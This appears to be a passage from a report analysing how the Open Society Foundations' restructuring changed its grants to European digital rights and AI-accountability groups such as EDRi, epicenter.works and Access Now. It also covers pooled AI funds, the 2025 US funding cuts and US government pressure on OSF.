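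Some OSF money probably still reached epicenter.works indirectly. EDRi gave it €12,500 in 2025, and OSF's Justice Initiative had funded EDRi's grants to four groups, including epicenter.works, for campaigning on secure communications. In 2021, OSF had planned to end or greatly reduce the Justice Initiative's work outside litigation.

Other groups publish less about their funding. OSF was one of six foundations that paid the core costs of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch group, in 2023. The OSF contract was due to expire in 2024, and the group hoped to renew it, according to its *Our finances*. Bits of Freedom also postponed hiring someone in 2023 because a grant had fallen through, but did not name the funder. In 2024 its income from foundations, excluding project grants, rose by 27%, and it still received some project money from OSF, according to its *Supporters & finances*. Neither document gives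 OSF's share of the group's funding, so the effect of the cuts cannot be calculated. The same is true of SNV, a Berlin think tank that named OSF first among its five largest funders in 2021, when its budget was €2.46 million.

These organisations are also more likely than most to have coped with the cuts, because they are well established and can afford to produce detailed annual accounts. A patients' group that quietly stopped working on AI would not show up in this comparison.

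Smaller groups did gain another place to apply, the European AI & Society Fund. It supported 38 organisations with €1.8 million in 2023 (*Annual Report 2023*), awarded €3.5 million in new grants in 2024 (*Our impact in 2024*), and was supporting 60 organisations by 2025 (*Annual report 2025*). Part of this growth came from foundations new to the fund, including MacArthur and Adessium.

### The funding shocks of 2025

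Comparisons that run into 2025 also include the effects of much larger cuts by the US government. President Trump froze US foreign aid that January, and his administration then cancelled most of the US Agency for International Development's programmes. In March it moved to end the federal grant of the Open Technology Fund, which pays for tools that help people evade online censorship and surveillance. For many internet freedom groups outside Europe, the US government had been a more important funder than OSF.

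EDRi and epicenter.works list no US government money in these accounts, so any effect of the cuts on them was indirect, mainly through competition from groups that had lost government grants and could turn to the same few foundations. EDRi's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes "significant funding shortfalls" among civil society organisations and attributes them to a range of geopolitical and other global causes, without singling out OSF or the US government.

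OSF's own effect is therefore clearest in 2024, after its European layoffs and before the US government's cuts. OSF's support for EDRi had already fallen by then, so the US cuts cannot explain the drop. That support rose again in 2025 because the Justice Initiative tripled its contribution, to €105,876.

EDRi's income also grew in 2025, but almost all of the increase came from companies. Corporate donations rose from about €105,000 to €417,000, including €250,000 from Vodafone Germany, while foundation grants barely changed. Three years earlier, EDRi member epicenter.works campaigned against a network fee that large telecoms companies wanted. A single corporate gift does not compromise EDRi, but a telecoms company is a less comfortable source of money than a foundation for a network that lobbies on how the EU regulates such companies.

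Some of EDRi's members were in a weaker position. In 2025 EDRi offered them small grants to strengthen their organisations and received 14 applications. It gave six groups, including La Quadrature du Net in France and Statewatch in Britain, between €6,000 and €10,000 each from its own unrestricted funds. Some of the money paid for staff retreats and outside advice, and some filled gaps in funding for running costs. EDRi did not say which funders had left those gaps.

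## Technology and AI grants under the new model

On 1 November 2023, a month after it began limiting new grants, OSF joined nine other foundations in an initiative to make AI serve the public interest. US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the initiative together with several government policies on AI. The other foundations were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Heising-Simons, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network and the Wallace Global Fund.

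The $200 million in headlines about this initiative was money the ten foundations had already invested, not a new pledge. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, first reported that the coalition would invest at least that much, but later in the article wrote that the foundations had already invested it and had not yet said how much more they would give. OSF's announcement, *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative*, supports the later statement. OSF wrote that the foundations "collectively have $200 million invested in this field" and would fund more projects, but gave no figure for the additional funding.

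OSF does not appear to have published its share. An equal split among the ten foundations would be $20 million each, but they differ greatly in size and in how long they have worked on AI.

Since the initiative set no minimum for new spending, OSF could join it without making an exception to its own limits. OSF's involvement also came through its United States programme, which was still largely intact, with jobs safe until at least March 2025. Laleh Ispahani, who ran the programme, spoke for OSF at the launch. She warned of racially biased "risk scoring" that keeps people in prison and of deepfake videos that erode trust in democracy, both familiar subjects for digital rights groups.

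The foundations agreed to align their grants with five aims set by Harris: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the accountability of AI companies, and international rules. A Ford spokesperson told Beasley that Ford mostly gave its AI grantees multiyear general support and wanted to persuade other funders to do the same. OSF's announcement described the work in general terms and named no grantees, so readers cannot tell from it what OSF paid for. The administration that sponsored the initiative left office less than 15 months later.

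### The goals OSF has announced since 2024

When OSF's board began approving goals under the opportunity model, technology was not among those that OSF announced.

| Goal | Announced or reported | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green economic development in six middle-income countries | July 2024 | $400 million | 8 years |
| Protection of environmental and other human rights defenders | By September 2025 | Not given | Not given |
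| Critical minerals in Africa | By September 2025 | Not given | 5 years |
| Democratic futures in Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal | By September 2025 | Not given | 8 years |
| Peace-building in Africa | By September 2025 | Not given | Not given |
| Democracy and economic security in the United States | May 2026 | $300 million | 5 years |

The green programme supports think tanks, governments and civil society groups in Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, Senegal, Malaysia and Indonesia. Nowrojee told the Associated Press, in an interview that ABC News republished, that the programme's questions included how to design tax breaks for clean technology and how to retrain workers. The Associated Press reported on the defenders' programme and the three African ones in *George Soros' philanthropy reaches for new ideas* (September 2025). In *‘We will not be intimidated into silence’*, Beaty (2026) reported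 on the American programme, the first under Alex Soros to work only in the United States.

In a Human Rights Day statement, reposted as *10 December 2024* (2024), OSF named broader aims that included alternatives to repressive policing, human rights litigation, political participation and new economic models led by the state. It said it would approve more programmes in 2025. In a fact sheet that November, OSF said its priorities had evolved to meet the current challenges of the climate crisis and new forms of authoritarianism. OSF may have a technology goal that it has not publicised, but it has announced its other large commitments prominently.

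In September 2025, more than two years after the board's vote, OSF had still not decided which programmes would continue in Europe, according to the Associated Press, although it insisted that it had not abandoned the continent. It also did not plan to replace the foreign aid that the US government had cut, which had supported many internet freedom groups outside Europe.

### Where technology work could still fit

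A technology group can still apply under another subject. A campaign against facial recognition could fit the work on policing, for example, and one against automated decisions on welfare claims could fit the American programme on rights and economic security. Neither would be an obvious priority, though. When Ispahani described the American programme's economic side to Beaty, she talked about living wages, child care and housing. The group would also have to persuade a team hired to work on something else.

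Litigation is a more promising route, because OSF has kept it as a permanent activity and has already used it for technology, for example through the Justice Initiative's growing support for EDRi. In the United States, OSF set aside $20 million of the new programme's money in 2026 for strategic litigation, the defence of non-profit organisations and efforts to track government corruption. A lawsuit over a government's use of AI might qualify, but it would compete with more urgent cases about the rule of law.

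OSF also funds ideas and makes impact investments, which are meant to earn a return as well as do good. Its work on ideas includes *The Ideas Letter*, a digital magazine that mostly commissions essays on political economy. Either budget could pay for research on AI or a stake in a technology company, but there is little public evidence that either has.

Network grants suit digital rights groups best because these grants do not depend on an approved goal. At least one large digital rights group seems to have received one.

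### What the grant records show

OSF's online database, Open Society Foundations' *Awarded Grants*, gives each grant's recipient, amount, length, region and purpose. No published count of its technology grants by year seems to exist. The larger or more clearly relevant grants in the database, in tax data and on listing sites are these:

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
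| 2022 | Access Now | $700,000 | 2 years | General support |
| 2022 | An organisation in the UK | $200,000 | 2 years | Research and legal analysis to promote reforms on AI regulation, technical standards and tech accountability |
| 2023 | Data Rights | $220,000 | 2 years | Accountability and fundamental rights in the digital sphere |
| 2024 | Access Now | $6,000,000 | 5 years | General support |
| 2024 | Reset Tech | $2,000,000 | Not given | Enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act |
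| 2024 | Aspiration | $2,000,000 | Not given | Enforcement of social media rules during the 2024 EU elections |

DevelopmentAid, a site that lists aid contracts and grants, has separate notices for the UK grant and the Data Rights grant, both titled *Europe and Central Asia* (2025). Kindora's *Open Society Institute*, a profile that draws on the institute's tax returns, lists the Reset Tech and Aspiration grants. Kindora dates them 2025, but its totals for grants, spending and assets match those in Open Society Institute's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024, so 2024 is almost certainly the right year.

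The clearest change is in funding for Access Now, an international digital rights group. OSF's support rose from an average of $350,000 a year under its 2022 grant to $1.2 million a year under its five-year 2024 grant. The tax data include a payment of exactly $1.2 million to Access Now, which supports the larger figure. This is the kind of long, flexible grant that OSF had promised, and it will last through several rounds of legislation.

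The two $2 million grants went to two American organisations for work on the EU's rules for online platforms, in a year when OSF's support for EDRi was 61% lower than in 2022. So even as OSF withdrew from the EU, it was paying for enforcement of the Digital Services Act, just as that work became urgent. OSF may have agreed to the grants before the new model was in place, and the recipients may have passed some of the money on to European groups.

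There is less evidence of support for AI accountability. The 2022 grant to the UK organisation is the only one in the table whose purpose mentions AI. In June 2023, OSF ran a contest for newsrooms, the Applied AI in Journalism Challenge, which awarded prizes for building AI tools rather than for accountability work. According to Open Society Foundations, 12 of more than 100 teams won $5,000 each and one of those 12 won another $25,000, for a total of $85,000.

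OSF may have continued to fund work on AI, since Kindora's list for 2024 includes only grants of $300,000 or more. The technology grants in the earlier table that came from the institute's 2020 return were all for $160,000 or less, and grants of that size could have been made in 2024 without appearing on Kindora's list. The comparison is therefore biased towards showing fewer and larger technology grants, which is also what OSF's new model would lead one to expect.

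Searching the whole database for "artificial intelligence", "digital rights" or "algorithm" would still miss some technology funding. OSF filed its 2022 grant to Access Now under "Democratic Practice" and "Human Rights Movements & Institutions" and described its purpose only as general support, which none of those terms would match. The European Network Against Racism, which won a grant from the European AI Fund in 2021, received $400,000 in general support from OSF in 2024 and could have spent all or none of it on AI. As OSF moves towards unrestricted grants, searches by subject will miss more of its technology funding.

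Comparing OSF's grants by year is also difficult because a five-year grant recorded under 2024 has no new entry in the next four years, even though the recipient is still getting money. OSF publishes its data late as well. In September 2025, the latest funding data on its website were for 2023, according to the Associated Press. Most grants made since the restructuring ended are therefore not yet available for comparison.

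The Foundation to Promote Open Society, the larger of OSF's two main American grantmaking bodies, disbursed about $491 million for charitable purposes in 2022, $775 million in 2023 and $504 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. Programme closures probably account for some of the 2023 peak. By July 2024, OSF was giving $300 million in final grants to organisations it would stop funding, according to the Associated Press interview with Nowrojee that ABC News republished. A technology grant from 2023, such as the one to Data Rights, could therefore be either continuing support or a final grant.

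OSF's published totals no longer help much in tracking its technology funding either. OSF published budgets for "Information & Digital Rights" in 2017 and 2018 and a spending figure for 2020, but its 2025 fact sheet divides the $1.2 billion it spent in 2024 only by region. More than half of that, $632 million, is listed under "Global".

### OSF's place in pooled funds

OSF remained a partner in the European AI & Society Fund after the restructuring. In February 2026 the fund listed OSF among its 17 current partners, the same number it had reported for 2025. The only former partners it listed were the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the Isocrates Foundation.

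Later figures suggest that OSF stayed. The Dutch lottery foundation Postcode Loterij joined with €1 million, and the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* gives a total of 20 funders since 2020. That total matches the 17 existing partners, plus the lottery and the two funders that had left. If OSF had also left and another foundation had replaced it, the total would have been 21.

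Partners sit on the fund's steering committee and can help select grantees, so OSF still has a say in European AI funding and perhaps access to expertise that it no longer employs itself. The fund raised €10 million from its 18 partners in 18 months but did not report how much OSF or any other partner gave. Contributions can be modest. In May 2025, the Ford Foundation approved a three-year grant of $450,000. Ford's records list the recipient as the Network of European Foundations, which hosts the fund, so a search for the fund's own name could miss the grant, and the same could happen with OSF's contribution.

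In the United States, OSF is not a partner in Humanity AI, the most prominent new pooled fund for public-interest AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten founding partners: the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. The fund awarded $8 million to its first 12 grantees, including $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and reserved $10 million for an open call. In September 2026, Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, which still described the fund as an initiative of ten philanthropies, offered grants of $75,000 to $1 million for American communities that want to shape how AI is built and used.

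Six of the ten foundations in the November 2023 initiative helped to found Humanity AI. The other four were OSF, Democracy Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Wallace Global Fund. OSF may have declined to be a founding partner, or may not have been asked. It could still be funding AI work in the United States, because a foundation can support the same organisations directly. Humanity AI's open call also concentrates on education, labour and the arts, which differ from OSF's traditional work on surveillance and free expression. Even so, six of OSF's former partners now have a joint budget and a public list of AI grantees, and OSF has announced nothing comparable.

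### Pressure from the US government

OSF's recent choices may also reflect its conflict with the Trump administration. In August 2025 President Trump accused George and Alex Soros of funding violent protest and said they should face racketeering charges. He called for charges again in September, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. OSF called the accusations "outrageous and false", the Associated Press reported.

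The pressure extended to other non-profits. In December 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, ordered law enforcement to investigate organisations that support antifa, a loose term for far-left groups. Trump's allies in Congress asked the tax authorities and the Justice Department to look into non-profits they accused of supporting terrorism or illegal immigration. When Beaty asked in May 2026 whether the department was investigating OSF, a spokesperson said it does not comment on investigations. Ispahani told her that OSF was continuing its work "unabated".

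This pressure came too late to explain the main changes to OSF's technology funding. OSF merged the Information Program with its journalism team in 2020, announced its withdrawal from most EU work in July 2023, and chose its first goals, none of them about technology, before Trump returned to office in January 2025.

The conflict more plausibly influenced what OSF did next in the United States. The $20 million for 2026, with its emphasis on lawsuits and defending non-profits, looks like a response to the administration. Money and staff time spent that way are not available for AI. OSF might also have avoided Humanity AI to spare the other foundations unwanted attention, or those foundations might have avoided OSF, but neither appears to have said so.

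The government's hostility could also limit what the public can learn about OSF's grants. OSF already omits some grants from its database when disclosure might endanger the recipient, and American groups may now have more reason to ask for that protection. If they do, the records for 2025 and 2026 will be less complete than those for earlier years.
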